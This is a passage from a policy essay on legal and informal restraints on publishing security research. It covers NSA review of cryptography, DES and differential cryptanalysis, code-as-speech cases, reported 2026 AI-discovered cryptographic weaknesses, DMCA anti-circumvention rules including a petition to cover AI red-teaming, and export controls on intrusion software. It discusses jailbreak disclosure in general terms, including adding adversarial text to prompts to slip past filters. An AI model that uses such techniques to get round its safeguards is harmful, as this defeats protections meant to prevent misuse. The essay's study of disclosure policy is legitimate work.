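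Some cryptographers sent the NSA their papers for review, but many never did. The NSA raised few objections, and the arrangement gradually fell out of use. It is hard to identify a secret that it protected. Public cryptography grew quickly in the 1980s, so the arrangement did not do the damage Davida expected, though this may be because so many people ignored it.

A request from the agency had more force with a company that depended on government business. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper by Merkle, who by then worked there, describing two new ciphers, Khufu and Khafre. Xerox agreed, but outside readers already had copies, and one copy reached John Gilmore, a programmer and campaigner, who posted it on the internet. Merkle presented the ciphers at a conference the next year, and other researchers soon found a weakness in Khafre. Anyone who had adopted Khafre while the paper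 was secret would not have been warned of that weakness.

### An attack that IBM and the NSA already knew

Differential cryptanalysis, which Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published in 1990, exposed Khafre's weakness. IBM and the NSA had known of the method since the 1970s.

The attacker encrypts two messages, P and P′, that differ in a way he has chosen. Many ciphers combine a message with a secret key K by an operation written ⊕, which compares two strings of bits and marks the places where they differ. When he compares the two results, the key drops out:

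(P ⊕ K) ⊕ (P′ ⊕ K) = P ⊕ P′

So he knows how the two scrambled messages differ, even though he doesn't know the key. The cipher then replaces groups of bits by looking them up in substitution tables. A badly designed table turns a particular input difference into a particular output difference much more often than chance would. The attacker follows these likely differences through the cipher, encrypts many pairs of messages and keeps the pairs that come out as predicted. These pairs fit some keys better than others, and with enough of them he can identify the right key.

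IBM's engineers discovered an attack now called differential cryptanalysis in 1974, while designing the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES). They chose the cipher's tables to resist it. The US government adopted DES in 1977, and banks used it for decades. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, explained in 1994 that IBM had kept the reasons for its choices secret after discussions with the NSA. Publishing them, he said, would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers and weakened the United States' advantage over other countries.

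DES held up well when Biham and Shamir applied their method to it. Their best attack needed about 2⁴⁷ chosen messages, roughly 140 trillion, which is more than any real attacker could have got a bank to encrypt. They also found that replacing the tables with random ones would have made the cipher far weaker. Biham and Shamir needed only a few thousand chosen messages to break the standard version of FEAL, a cipher that Japan's telephone company published in 1987.

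Secrecy therefore gave the NSA about sixteen years in which it could use the technique against foreign ciphers whose designers had not heard of it. How much it learned that way is still unknown. Secrecy did little harm to users of DES, because the people who knew the technique had designed DES to resist it. It harmed designers elsewhere, who went on making ciphers with a flaw that IBM knew how to avoid, and everyone who relied on those ciphers. Secrecy also damaged trust. Academics could see that IBM had chosen the tables for some reason it would not give, and many suspected that the NSA had planted a weakness. A company that replaced the tables with its own as a precaution would probably have made its encryption weaker.

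An AI developer that quietly repaired a weakness common to many language models would leave its competitors' customers exposed in the same way.

### Code as speech

In the 1990s the government still treated encryption software as a munition, and posting it on the internet counted as export. Two academics challenged these rules in court.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish them, and it said he did. He sued in 1995, and the department then conceded that he could publish the paper without a licence. Before the case reached an appeal, the government moved control of most encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department, whose rules let anyone send a program abroad in a printed book but required a licence to post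 the same text online.

In *Bernstein v. United States*, a panel of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit ruled two to one for Bernstein in May 1999. The majority held that cryptographers use source code, the version of a program that people write and read, to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. It therefore found that the licensing scheme was a prior restraint on speech, and an unlawful one because officials could refuse a licence on vague grounds, had no firm deadline and faced no review by a court. The majority stressed that it was not ruling on all software. The dissenting judge thought source code was chiefly a tool for making a computer encrypt things, and only occasionally a way of expressing ideas.

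In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion, which has had no force as precedent since. The government then relaxed its rules, and the rehearing never took place. Bernstein also challenged the new rules, but a judge dismissed his case in 2003 after government lawyers said they did not intend to enforce the rules against work like his.

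Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him that he could export the printed chapter of his textbook without a licence but needed one for most of the programs in electronic form. The trial judge ruled against him in 1998, reasoning that encryption code mainly performs a function and rarely expresses ideas. In April 2000, the Sixth Circuit reversed that ruling in *Junger v. Daley*, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it added that courts must consider what the code can do, and that a strong enough interest in national security could justify regulating it. It sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules met that test.

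*Junger* still stands, but it gives less protection than the ruling people usually quote. Its reasoning would probably extend to a jailbreak, since a prompt in plain English is at least as expressive as a computer program. But a prompt also does something when a user pastes it into a model, and *Junger* leaves room for a government to argue that this function justifies some control.

The rules of January 2000 settled most of the practical dispute. Anyone could post publicly available encryption source code without a licence or prior review, provided they emailed the government a copy or the web address by the time they posted it. Companies could export most mass-market encryption products after a single technical review.

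### Weaknesses in encryption now in use

RSA and other older public-key methods depend on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time, but a large quantum computer could. NIST, the US standards agency, has so far approved several post-quantum methods for this reason. These depend on different problems, and organisations are slowly switching to them. If an AI model found a better way to solve the problems behind the older methods, organisations would have to switch sooner.

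In November 2026 outsiders could only guess whether AI companies were withholding results too dangerous to publish. On the 28th the mathematician Cook (2026) mentioned this speculation in *Cryptography in the Age of AI* and gave a reason to doubt it. Four days later, the NSA (2026) announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries to the government that affected some cryptographic systems in use. It called these discoveries and the prospect of quantum computers a "significant threat" and told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their switch.

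The NSA, the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office issued a calmer statement the same day. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, quote its assurance that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The two announcements are compatible because, as the NSA pointed out, adversaries already collect encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, so a weakness that nobody can exploit today may still expose today's messages. But readers had to work this out for themselves. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, describe a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets before the administration and the companies coordinated their message.

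That message included a joint statement with OpenAI that Anthropic (2026) posted on 5 December. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, so they had always existed. They did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

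The companies also promised to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. They said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and were adding safeguards to stop both commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The secrecy of the findings now depends partly on these safeguards, because a jailbreak might let a customer look for the same weaknesses.

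### Reports of a pause

The joint statement did not mention stopping any research. Several news organisations reported that the government had asked for research to be stopped, but they disagreed on the details and relied mostly on anonymous sources.

The New York Times broke the story on 3 December. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the agency had asked the two companies to pause this research and confine further work to a small team that coordinated with it. On 6 December, Axios reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) that the affair began with private talks in the summer. Reuters published the most detailed account the same day, available as Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026).

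| Account | Companies | Timing | Did the work stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times, via Faisal | OpenAI and Anthropic | The agency made its request in "recent weeks" | Neither company had confirmed or denied the request |
| Axios, by VandeHei | Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google | Talks since summer; no date for the request | Unclear whether all complied |
| Reuters, via Geo News | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Anthropic since October, Google in November | All three paused |
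| Joint statement, posted by Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI | No dates | Does not mention a pause |

The accounts also describe the discoveries differently. According to VandeHei, the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The joint statement refers to weaknesses already found. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a weakness may greatly reduce the computing power an attack needs but still leave the attack impractical. Faisal, summarizing the Financial Times's reporting, adds that the companies had not broken RSA-2048, a widely used form of RSA.

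Reuters' two sources said the NSA was also considering longer-lasting rules. People in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work, the agency would get a first look at any significant finding, and companies would limit their customers' ability to search for weaknesses. The agency had shown the companies its proposals, but Reuters could not establish whether they were meant as formal requirements, how the government would impose them or who would enforce them. Reuters noted that the government rarely uses clearances to restrict theoretical science, and that the proposed rules would be the most stringent American limits on cryptographic technology since the 1990s.

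American AI companies employ experts from many countries, and foreigners cannot ordinarily get a US clearance. One source told Reuters that, under the proposed clearance rules, some of these experts could be barred from reading their own work if it were classified. The study group of 1981 avoided this problem, since an author who disagreed with the agency could publish anyway.

A first look would also give the discoveries to an agency that both breaks and protects codes. In this case the NSA pressed for repair, publicly and sooner than the companies had expected, according to VandeHei. But it had kept differential cryptanalysis secret for well over a decade when that suited its codebreaking. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the security expert Soghoian (2026) argues that the government's procedure for deciding whether to use or disclose a flaw is biased. He wants NIST to speak for the government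 on such matters.

### A result that outsiders could check

Two days before the government's warning, Anthropic had published other cryptographic discoveries in full. They concern lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the shortest distance between points in such a grid appears to be very hard, even for a quantum computer, and several post-quantum methods depend on that difficulty. Some use "structured" lattices, whose extra regularity allows smaller keys but might also help an attacker.

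The Record reported in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (December 2026) that an internal Claude model produced the results in Anthropic's four papers, with computer-checked proofs. One paper describes a new attack on problems involving certain structured lattices, though the attack would need a quantum computer. The other three support the security of some kinds of lattice system. If Anthropic had been in a holding pattern since October, as one of Reuters' sources said, that evidently did not stop it from publishing this work.

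Outside cryptographers could assess the attack within days. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (November 2026), in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, found that the attack did not break the NIST standards but expected it to improve. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, wrote that the attack would need a quantum computer of "astronomical proportions" to threaten any system in use and did not affect methods using unstructured lattices. Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, also saw no immediate threat but thought nobody could safely dismiss the result.

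Readers could check these judgements against the papers, and engineers choosing between structured and unstructured lattices had a new reason to reconsider their choice. The public can neither check the unpublished discoveries nor use them to guide design decisions. The discoveries have had some independent scrutiny. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, December 2026) reports that Britain's cyber agency, which the United States had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. But the agency belongs to a close intelligence ally and did not publish the evidence either.

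Anthropic had a good reason for treating the two sets of discoveries differently. The lattice attack needs a machine that does not exist, so publishing it gave no one an attack they could use. The other weaknesses affect systems that people rely on now, and the companies may have feared that a capable attacker could build on them before everyone had switched. A law that banned publishing any attack on encryption would have suppressed the lattice papers along with the details of the other weaknesses.

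### Delaying disclosure and slowing research

Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for helping to found modern cryptography, accepts temporary secrecy but objects to slowing down the research itself. She regards responsible disclosure as essential for discoveries that threaten working systems, especially when people need time to assess them and prepare a defence. She argues that people come to trust encryption because it survives attempts to break it, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as *Fortune* disclosed with her article, but her argument does not depend on that commercial interest and matches a principle that cryptographers have followed for decades.

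Her distinction does not fully address one reason officials had for wanting a pause. VandeHei reports that some in the intelligence agencies feared China could steal the work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. A discovery that a company withholds can still be stolen from its computers, a risk that does not arise if nobody makes the discovery. The companies say they have tightened their security, but an official who doubted that they could keep out a foreign intelligence service would still have grounds for asking them to stop the work.

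Pausing research also loses time. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months and that, by some estimates, China's AI models were only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right and Chinese researchers kept working on the problem, Anthropic lost nearly two-thirds of its lead by pausing. This calculation is crude because a general lead in AI may differ from a lead in codebreaking. The risk of losing that lead does explain why the joint statement cited Goldwasser's warning that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, although both companies had reportedly slowed their own research.

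Critics outside the companies made similar points. In *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, a commentary for the think tank ITIF, Castro (2026) argues that limiting the search for weaknesses could leave Americans more exposed. Soghoian told Reuters there was "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sided with the government. In a podcast quoted by Reuters, he called encryption "a little bit of special case" because the government's interest in it is so strong, and said it was right for officials to decide who sees what and when.

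The precedents mostly favour Goldwasser. In 1978 the NSA tried to suppress ideas that others already had, and Biham and Shamir eventually found what IBM had kept secret. But sixteen years passed before they published it, and DES users were protected throughout. Secrecy can work for a long time when few people are able to look for what is hidden. Few people outside government could do that in the 1970s, but by December 2026 anyone with access to a strong enough model might be able to.

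### Restraint without a criminal law

A request can take effect faster than a law. The 1933 bill took ten weeks to become law, which was quick, but the NSA only had to persuade a handful of companies. As far as outsiders know, the details of the weaknesses have stayed secret, while the public has received a warning and an official recommendation about what to do. This was possible because a single remedy, moving to post-quantum methods, covers the weaknesses whichever algorithms they affect. Users of an AI model with an undisclosed jailbreak seldom have such a remedy, because they can't repair the safeguard themselves and may not know which other model is safer.

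It is also unclear how voluntary the restraint was. VandeHei reports that the NSA scrutinises unreleased models more closely than the public knows and sometimes slows their release, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to a secret regulatory regime, though he approves of how officials handled the encryption discoveries. A company that needs the government's goodwill to release its next model will, like Xerox in 1989, find it hard to refuse a request.

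People who object to an informal request also have little chance of challenging it. Bernstein could sue because the government had a written rule and had told him in writing that it applied to him. The judges could examine the rule's deadlines, its standards and the lack of any appeal. Even the voluntary scheme of 1981 had a published procedure and a committee for disagreements. The requests of 2026 have no known text, so a researcher at Anthropic whose project stopped in October would struggle to show a court what the government had ordered. A customer who wanted the results would find it even harder.

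Because of the secrecy, independent cryptographers cannot test whether the weaknesses are as serious, or as limited, as statements from the government and the companies suggest. It also leaves the people who maintain encryption software, many of them volunteers, not knowing which parts to replace first. Soghoian complains that the experts who could explain the situation were staying quiet, and argues that the government should brief cryptographers and leave them free to talk. He also thinks panic is an expensive way to bring about a major upgrade. Reuters reported that the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell dramatically after the announcement of 2 December.

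When officials withhold the facts, people look for clues in what organisations do. Johnson (2026), in *NIST mulls more ‘aggressive’ timeline on PQC migration*, reports that Google's Chrome browser would stop trusting some website certificates that use an older signature method, and that NIST was considering retiring older cryptography sooner. An outsider could easily take the choice of method as a hint about where the weakness lay. Some former government experts told Johnson that the moves were meant more to prepare for future uncertainty than to respond to a current break. Without the findings, outsiders can't tell which reading is correct, and attackers can see the same clues.

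A private request works only on people the government can identify in advance. The NSA knew which three companies to approach because they had disclosed their progress. If the government asked Corvid and its main rivals to keep quiet about universal jailbreaks, their staff might comply, but nobody would know to ask Ines until she had posted hers.

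## Two laws that caught security research by accident: copyright circumvention and intrusion-software controls

In 1998 Congress banned people from breaking the digital locks on films and music. In 2013 a group of governments agreed to control exports of the tools behind commercial spyware. The wording of both rules unintentionally covered outside security researchers like Ines, who hold no government secrets and have signed no agreement. American researchers waited eighteen years for a broad exemption from the copyright law, and the governments took four years to correct the export control.

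### The ban on breaking digital locks

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to bypass a technical lock, such as the encryption on a DVD or a password on a program, that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work (quoted in the Library of Congress's 2024 rule on exemptions). It also bans making, selling, offering to the public or otherwise providing any "technology, product, service, device, component, or part thereof" designed mainly to break such a lock. Copyright owners can sue, and anyone who violates either ban wilfully and for profit faces up to five years in prison for a first offence.

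Congress wanted to stop piracy. Digital copies are perfect, and one person who writes a copying program can equip millions of others, so it made sense to target the people who make such programs. Congress also included permanent exceptions in the law for encryption research and security testing, and a clause preserving freedom of speech and of the press.

The word "technology" caused the trouble, because a paper that explains how to defeat a lock could count as technology that its authors provide to the public. The permanent exceptions were too narrow to remove the risk. One covers testing a computer or network with its owner's permission. The other covers only encryption research, and only if the researcher first tried to get permission. Someone who studied a different sort of lock had no clear protection.

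### The watermark paper

In September 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a group of record and technology companies, invited the public to attack its proposed protections for music and offered $10,000 for a successful attack. Four of the protections were watermarks, faint signals hidden in a recording that a player could detect and use to refuse unauthorised copies.

Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, entered the challenge with colleagues from Princeton, Rice University and Xerox. For each watermark, they had a marked and an unmarked copy of one song, which they could compare to work out what the mark changed. They then removed the mark from a different song and sent it to SDMI's automatic tester, which checked that the mark was gone and the music still sounded acceptable. They had defeated all four watermarks by the time the challenge closed in early October.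 Winners had to sign a confidentiality agreement to collect the money, so the team gave up the prize to publish.

They planned to present their paper at a workshop in Pittsburgh in April 2001. On 9 April Matthew Oppenheim, a recording-industry lawyer writing for SDMI, told Felten that publication "could subject you and your research team to actions" under the Act. He argued that SDMI had permitted the team to attack the watermarks but not to tell anyone how they had done it. His clients had some reason to worry, because one of the watermarks was already in use on commercial discs. The team withdrew the paper on 26 April, and the industry then said it had never intended to sue.

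In June the authors asked a federal court to declare that they could publish. They presented the paper in August, after the industry had dropped its objections. Government lawyers argued that the Act did not threaten scientists like the authors, and in November the judge dismissed the case because he saw no live dispute.

The delay lasted less than four months and did little lasting harm, but the threat worked despite its weak legal basis. The ban on breaking digital locks did not take effect until 28 October 2000, after the challenge had closed, so the case against the team would have rested mainly on the claim that publishing a paper counted as trafficking in a tool for breaking them. No court ever ruled on that claim. The industry also gained little from the threat, since SDMI stopped work that spring without adopting a final standard.

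### Selling a tool, posting a tool and describing a flaw

On 16 July 2001 FBI agents in Las Vegas arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer, the day after he spoke at the hacker conference DEF CON about weak security in e-books. The charge concerned a program he had written for his employer, the Moscow company ElcomSoft, which sold it online, though many people assumed he was in jail for his talk. The program, which was legal in Russia, removed the restrictions on Adobe's e-books so that a buyer could copy a book or have a computer read it aloud.

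Adobe had complained to the FBI, but a week after the arrest it called for Sklyarov's release. He spent three weeks in jail and several more months in the United States before prosecutors let him go home in return for his testimony. They tried his employer, ElcomSoft, instead, and a jury acquitted it in December 2002. Jurors said afterwards that they thought the program was illegal but did not believe the company had meant to break the law. The requirement of wilfulness therefore protected the company at trial, but it had not prevented Sklyarov's detention.

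The distinction between the talk and the program did not reassure everyone. In August 2001 the Dutch cryptographer Niels Ferguson announced that he had broken an Intel system that protected video on its way to the screen. He refused to publish the details because he often travelled to the United States and feared arrest or a lawsuit there. Other researchers published an attack on the same system within months.

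Film studios had more success against a magazine. The hacker quarterly *2600* had posted DeCSS, a program that unlocked DVDs. In 2000 a federal court ordered the magazine to take the program down and stop linking to other copies, and an appeals court upheld the order in November 2001. Like the court in *Junger*, the appeals court accepted that code is speech, but it held that Congress could regulate what the program did when someone ran it.

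These cases leave a workable line between describing a flaw and distributing a ready-to-use tool, although the courts never drew it exactly. Ines could probably explain how a lock fails, but she would run a much greater risk by posting a program that opened it. The line is harder to apply to a jailbreak, because the full prompt is both an explanation and a working tool.

### Exemptions that expire every three years

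Congress foresaw that the ban might block lawful uses, so it allowed the Librarian of Congress to grant temporary exemptions every three years, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2026) explains that applicants must show that the ban is harming their lawful use of a class of works, or is likely to within three years. It also notes that the Librarian can exempt people who break a lock but cannot exempt trafficking in tools. A researcher with an exemption may therefore be allowed to open a device but unsure whether she may share the program that opened it.

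The first exemption for security research came after the law had delayed a warning to people whose computers were at risk. In 2005 Sony BMG was selling music discs that installed hidden copy-protection software on buyers' computers and left those computers open to attack. Felten and his student Alex Halderman knew of the problem but spent several weeks consulting lawyers before they could speak safely. Another researcher, Mark Russinovich, disclosed the problem first, on 31 October, and Sony soon recalled the discs.

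| Rulemaking | What researchers could open in order to study its security |
|---|---|
| 2006 | Copy-protected music discs that endangered computers |
| 2010 | Video games on personal computers; the exemption for discs lapsed |
| 2012 | Nothing, because the exemption for games lapsed too |
| 2015 | Voting machines at once; other consumer devices, cars and some medical implants after a year's delay |
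| 2018 | Programs on any lawfully acquired device, or on a system whose owner or operator agrees |
| 2021 | The same, but breaking another law no longer cancels the exemption |
| 2024 | The same |

The current exemption protects "good-faith security research", meaning testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw. The researcher must have lawfully acquired the device or have permission from the system's owner or operator, and she must work in an environment designed to avoid harm to the public. She must use what she learns mainly to make such devices or their users safer, and must not handle it in a way that helps people infringe copyright. If she meets these conditions, she needs no official permission for each project. The exemption does not protect her from other laws, such as those on computer crime.

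Researchers still have to ask for the exemption to be renewed every three years. In *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*, Blaze and Bellovin (2026) swear that it is still needed. Both are computer scientists who helped win the broad exemption in 2015, and one has since been threatened with litigation over his research on voting systems. They also know of software makers who have threatened journalists for reporting on security research. The petition doesn't name the companies or their targets, and Blaze and Bellovin want the exemption, but they made the statement under penalty of perjury.

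Critics have also tried to overturn the law itself. In 2016 Matthew Green, a cryptographer who wanted to publish a book on security research, and the engineer Andrew Huang sued, arguing that section 1201 violated the First Amendment. Government lawyers eventually conceded that the law did not forbid Green's book. In 2024 a federal appeals court rejected the broader challenge, reasoning that the law mostly regulates conduct and has many applications that raise no free-speech problem.

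### The request to cover AI red-teaming

For the 2024 rulemaking, Jonathan Weiss petitioned the Copyright Office to let researchers bypass the protections on generative AI models to study bias. Supporters widened his request to "trustworthiness" research, including work on discrimination, harmful answers and copied material. They feared that the existing exemption for security research did not cover this work, since a model that discriminates may have no security flaw. The Justice Department's computer-crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to stress the value of AI safety research. NTIA, which the Office must consult, also supported enabling such research.

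According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), supporters identified three obstacles: AI companies require accounts, which they can suspend; they limit how many requests a user may send; and they filter requests and answers, so researchers often have to add adversarial text to a prompt to get past the filters. Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers (2024) argued that the many signatures on an open letter showed a high likelihood of a chilling effect. The signatures show that people are worried, but not how many projects they gave up or whether copyright law was the reason.

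Opponents included groups representing film and music companies and the bodies that license the locks on DVDs and Blu-ray discs. They said the exemption was so broad it could cover a disc player with an AI feature. They also said that supporters had not identified any lock researchers needed to break, and that the real obstacle was AI companies' terms of use, which the Copyright Office cannot waive. Finally, they argued that a copyright rulemaking was the wrong place to make new law about AI.

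The Register, Shira Perlmutter, recommended refusal, though she accepted much of what the researchers said. She found that the research was probably lawful under copyright law, and noted that jailbreak papers had reduced the risk of harm by showing only a few examples or shortening the dangerous answers. But she objected that the researchers' difficulties came from companies that ran the models on their own systems and could close an account with or without section 1201. She also thought the research was unlikely to involve breaking a lock on a copyrighted work, because someone who types a prompt into a hosted model may never gain access to the model itself, only to programs that pass messages back and forth.

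She found another problem in the wording that supporters had borrowed from the security exemption. That wording would have covered research done with the permission of the system's owner or operator, but the operator was the one forbidding the research. The condition works well for researchers testing their own phones, but it is useless for research on a model that runs on Corvid's computers.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* calls the Office's reasoning "actually good news" because it made clear that common AI research techniques do not by themselves violate section 1201. That is a fair reading, and the reasoning would probably protect Ines, whose prompts produced answers that Corvid wanted to block but did not give her a copy of its software. But it is only an agency's view of a thin record, and a court could disagree. The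 Register left open how section 1201 applies to models that run on a user's own device. She suggested that Congress might wish to act and invited researchers to return in the next rulemaking if they could show harm from section 1201 itself.

That rulemaking (docket 2026-4) opened in June 2026. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) reports that the Office finished reviewing 43 renewal petitions on 28 October. The Register intends to recommend keeping every current exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which faces a fuller review. If the Librarian agrees, the security-research exemption will run until October 2030. The Office has grouped the medical-device repair exemption and the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. Supporters' evidence is due on 7 December 2026, opponents' on 22 February 2027 and replies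 on 22 March.

Renewal has become easier, since the Office now expects only a paragraph or two and a sworn declaration when nobody raises serious opposition. But a right that lapses unless someone files a form is a weak basis for a research career, as the gap after 2012 showed. *US Copyright Register Perlmutter Addresses Law and Policy Issues During Oversight Hearing* reports that Perlmutter said at a May 2026 hearing that it was time for Congress to consider making some exemptions permanent, and gave the repair of farm machinery as her example.

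### What the ban did to piracy

The ban did hurt companies that sold copying tools openly. 321 Studios, an American firm whose software copied DVDs, lost in court in 2004 and closed that year. Supporters of the law can also point to the large legal trade in films and music that developed while it was in force. In a 2017 study, the Copyright Office concluded that the overall structure of section 1201 remained sound.

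It is much harder to show that the ban reduced copying. DeCSS stayed easy to find after the order against *2600*, and opponents printed the code on T-shirts and turned it into verse. By 2009, record companies had stopped putting locks on most downloaded songs. Legal services may have grown more because of price and convenience than because of the ban, and nobody can observe how much piracy there would have been without the ban.

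The drafters' best defence is that most of the harm to research came from threats that went beyond what the law required. Prosecutors never charged a scholar over a paper, and government lawyers rejected the broadest reading of the law when researchers sued. But Congress had let private companies enforce the law, and a company can send a threatening letter without first persuading a prosecutor. An AI law that let developers sue over published jailbreaks would give Corvid the same power over Ines.

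### Export controls on "intrusion software"

The other measure was a response to spyware. Journalists and campaigners had found software from European companies, such as FinFisher and Hacking Team, on dissidents' devices. In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about forty countries coordinate export controls on weapons and sensitive technology, added such products to their common control list. The arrangement has no direct legal force, so each member has to write the controls into its own law.

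The list defines "intrusion software" as software "specially designed or modified to avoid detection by 'monitoring tools'", such as antivirus programs, or to "defeat 'protective countermeasures'". The software must also either extract or alter data, or change "the standard execution path of a program" so that the program carries out instructions from outside.

The drafters controlled the equipment and software used for the "generation, operation or delivery" of intrusion software, such as the console from which a police force runs its spyware. They did not control intrusion software itself, because they knew that victims carry infected laptops across borders and that researchers exchange samples of malicious code. But they also controlled "technology" for the "development" of intrusion software. In export law, technology means the specific information someone needs to make a thing, so this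 control caught security research by accident.

Suppose a researcher in Boston finds a flaw in a web browser made in Norway, and the US government applies the controls as it proposed in 2015.

1. To prove that the flaw is real, she writes a short program that gets round the browser's protections and makes it run her instructions. The program meets the definition of intrusion software.
2. She writes a report explaining how the program works, so that the maker can reproduce the problem. Her explanation may count as technology for developing intrusion software.
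3. She emails the report to Norway, which is an export. Explaining it to a Norwegian colleague in her own office could count as one too.
4. She needs a licence first, because the proposal required one for every country except Canada.

She would need no licence to post the same report on a public website, because export rules exempt published information. The proposal thus hindered coordinated disclosure but not full disclosure. Commerce Department officials said that a bare description of a flaw would not need a licence. That helped less than they may have thought, because makers often want a working demonstration before they will believe a report.

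(A jailbreak prompt would probably fall outside the definition. The "protective countermeasures" on the list are techniques for running code safely on a computer, and a model's refusal to answer is something different.)

### Objections and withdrawals

The Commerce Department published its proposal in May 2015 and received more than 260 comments, most of them critical. Google warned that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences, because its engineers discuss flaws with colleagues and other companies worldwide. In December, 125 members of the House of Representatives asked the White House to reconsider.

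European countries and Japan had already put the controls into force. In September 2015 Hewlett-Packard withdrew as sponsor of Mobile Pwn2Own, a contest due to be held in Tokyo that November. Contestants win prizes for breaking into phones, and the sponsor passes their methods to the phone makers so they can fix the flaws. The company's lawyers thought moving these methods out of Japan had become too complicated. The same year Grant Willcox, a student at Northumbria University in England, left working attack code out of his published dissertation, citing both the Wassenaar controls and his university's ethics rules.

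The contest returned to Tokyo in October 2016 under a new sponsor, while the Wassenaar wording was still unchanged. The control therefore allowed the event, but the legal advice needed to hold it cost enough that one large company gave up. A student or a small firm could not have afforded that advice.

Some of the blame belongs to the American proposal rather than the international text. The Commerce Department had offered almost none of the usual exceptions for low-risk exports, and said it would normally refuse licences for products containing previously unknown attacks. The Wassenaar list already exempted published information and basic scientific research, and European governments had applied the controls for months without a comparable outcry. But the Wassenaar exemptions did not mention private reports of flaws to a product's maker, which are how most flaws get repaired.

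### The repair

In early 2016 the US government dropped its proposal and agreed to renegotiate the international wording. It added security specialists to its delegation, including Katie Moussouris, who had set up Microsoft's programme for paying people who report flaws. The first attempt, in December 2016, produced little. A year later the members agreed that the controls on technology would not apply to "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response".

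Vulnerability disclosure now means identifying a flaw, reporting it to the people "responsible for conducting or coordinating remediation", or analysing it with them, in order to resolve it. Incident response means exchanging the information needed to deal with an attack. The members also narrowed the control on software. It had referred vaguely to operating and communicating with intrusion software, and it now refers to "command and control", which describes what a spyware console does and leaves out many ordinary security tools.

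The exemption depends on who receives the information and why. The researcher in Boston could send her full report to the browser's maker, or to a coordination centre such as CERT/CC. The exemption does not clearly let her send it to a foreign colleague to check her work, because the colleague is not responsible for fixing the flaw. A law on jailbreaks that copied the wording would let Ines report to Corvid, but might stop her from asking another researcher to check her findings.

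The United States published its rule in October 2021 and put it into force in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. The rule adopted the 2017 exemptions and added a licence exception that lets people send many controlled security tools to most countries without applying for a licence. The main restrictions apply to sales to certain governments, and to exporters who know or have reason to know that someone will use the product to break into a system without its owner's permission. American researchers were never subject to the 2013 wording, because the comments of 2015 had stopped it.

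### Effect on the spyware trade

Hacking Team announced in 2015 that it was complying with the new controls, and Italy gave it a general licence to export to many countries. That July an intruder published the company's internal files, which showed that it had sold to Sudan's government, among others. Italy revoked the general licence in 2016, so the company had to apply separately for sales outside Europe. The controls allowed officials to restrict the company's exports, but they did so only after the leak had embarrassed them.

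Germany offers better evidence. Munich prosecutors investigated FinFisher for selling spyware to Turkey without a licence. The business became insolvent in 2022, and the prosecutors charged four former managers in 2023. The case was possible because the law required a licence for such software. FinFisher's insolvency does not show that fewer people were spied on, and other suppliers were ready to take its customers.

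The best-known of these was NSO Group in Israel, a country that follows the Wassenaar lists without being a member. Export licensing can stop a sale only if the government wants to stop it, and Israel's defence ministry licensed the company's exports of Pegasus, a program that takes over phones. Government customers used Pegasus against journalists and opposition politicians.

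## China's 2021 rules on publishing vulnerabilities

Unlike the copyright and export laws, which restricted security researchers by accident, China's Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products restrict them deliberately. Since 1 September 2021, the regulations have controlled when people may publish a flaw in software or hardware and whom they may tell beforehand. They apply even to people who have never worked for the government or seen a state secret, so they are an example of a general ban in force.

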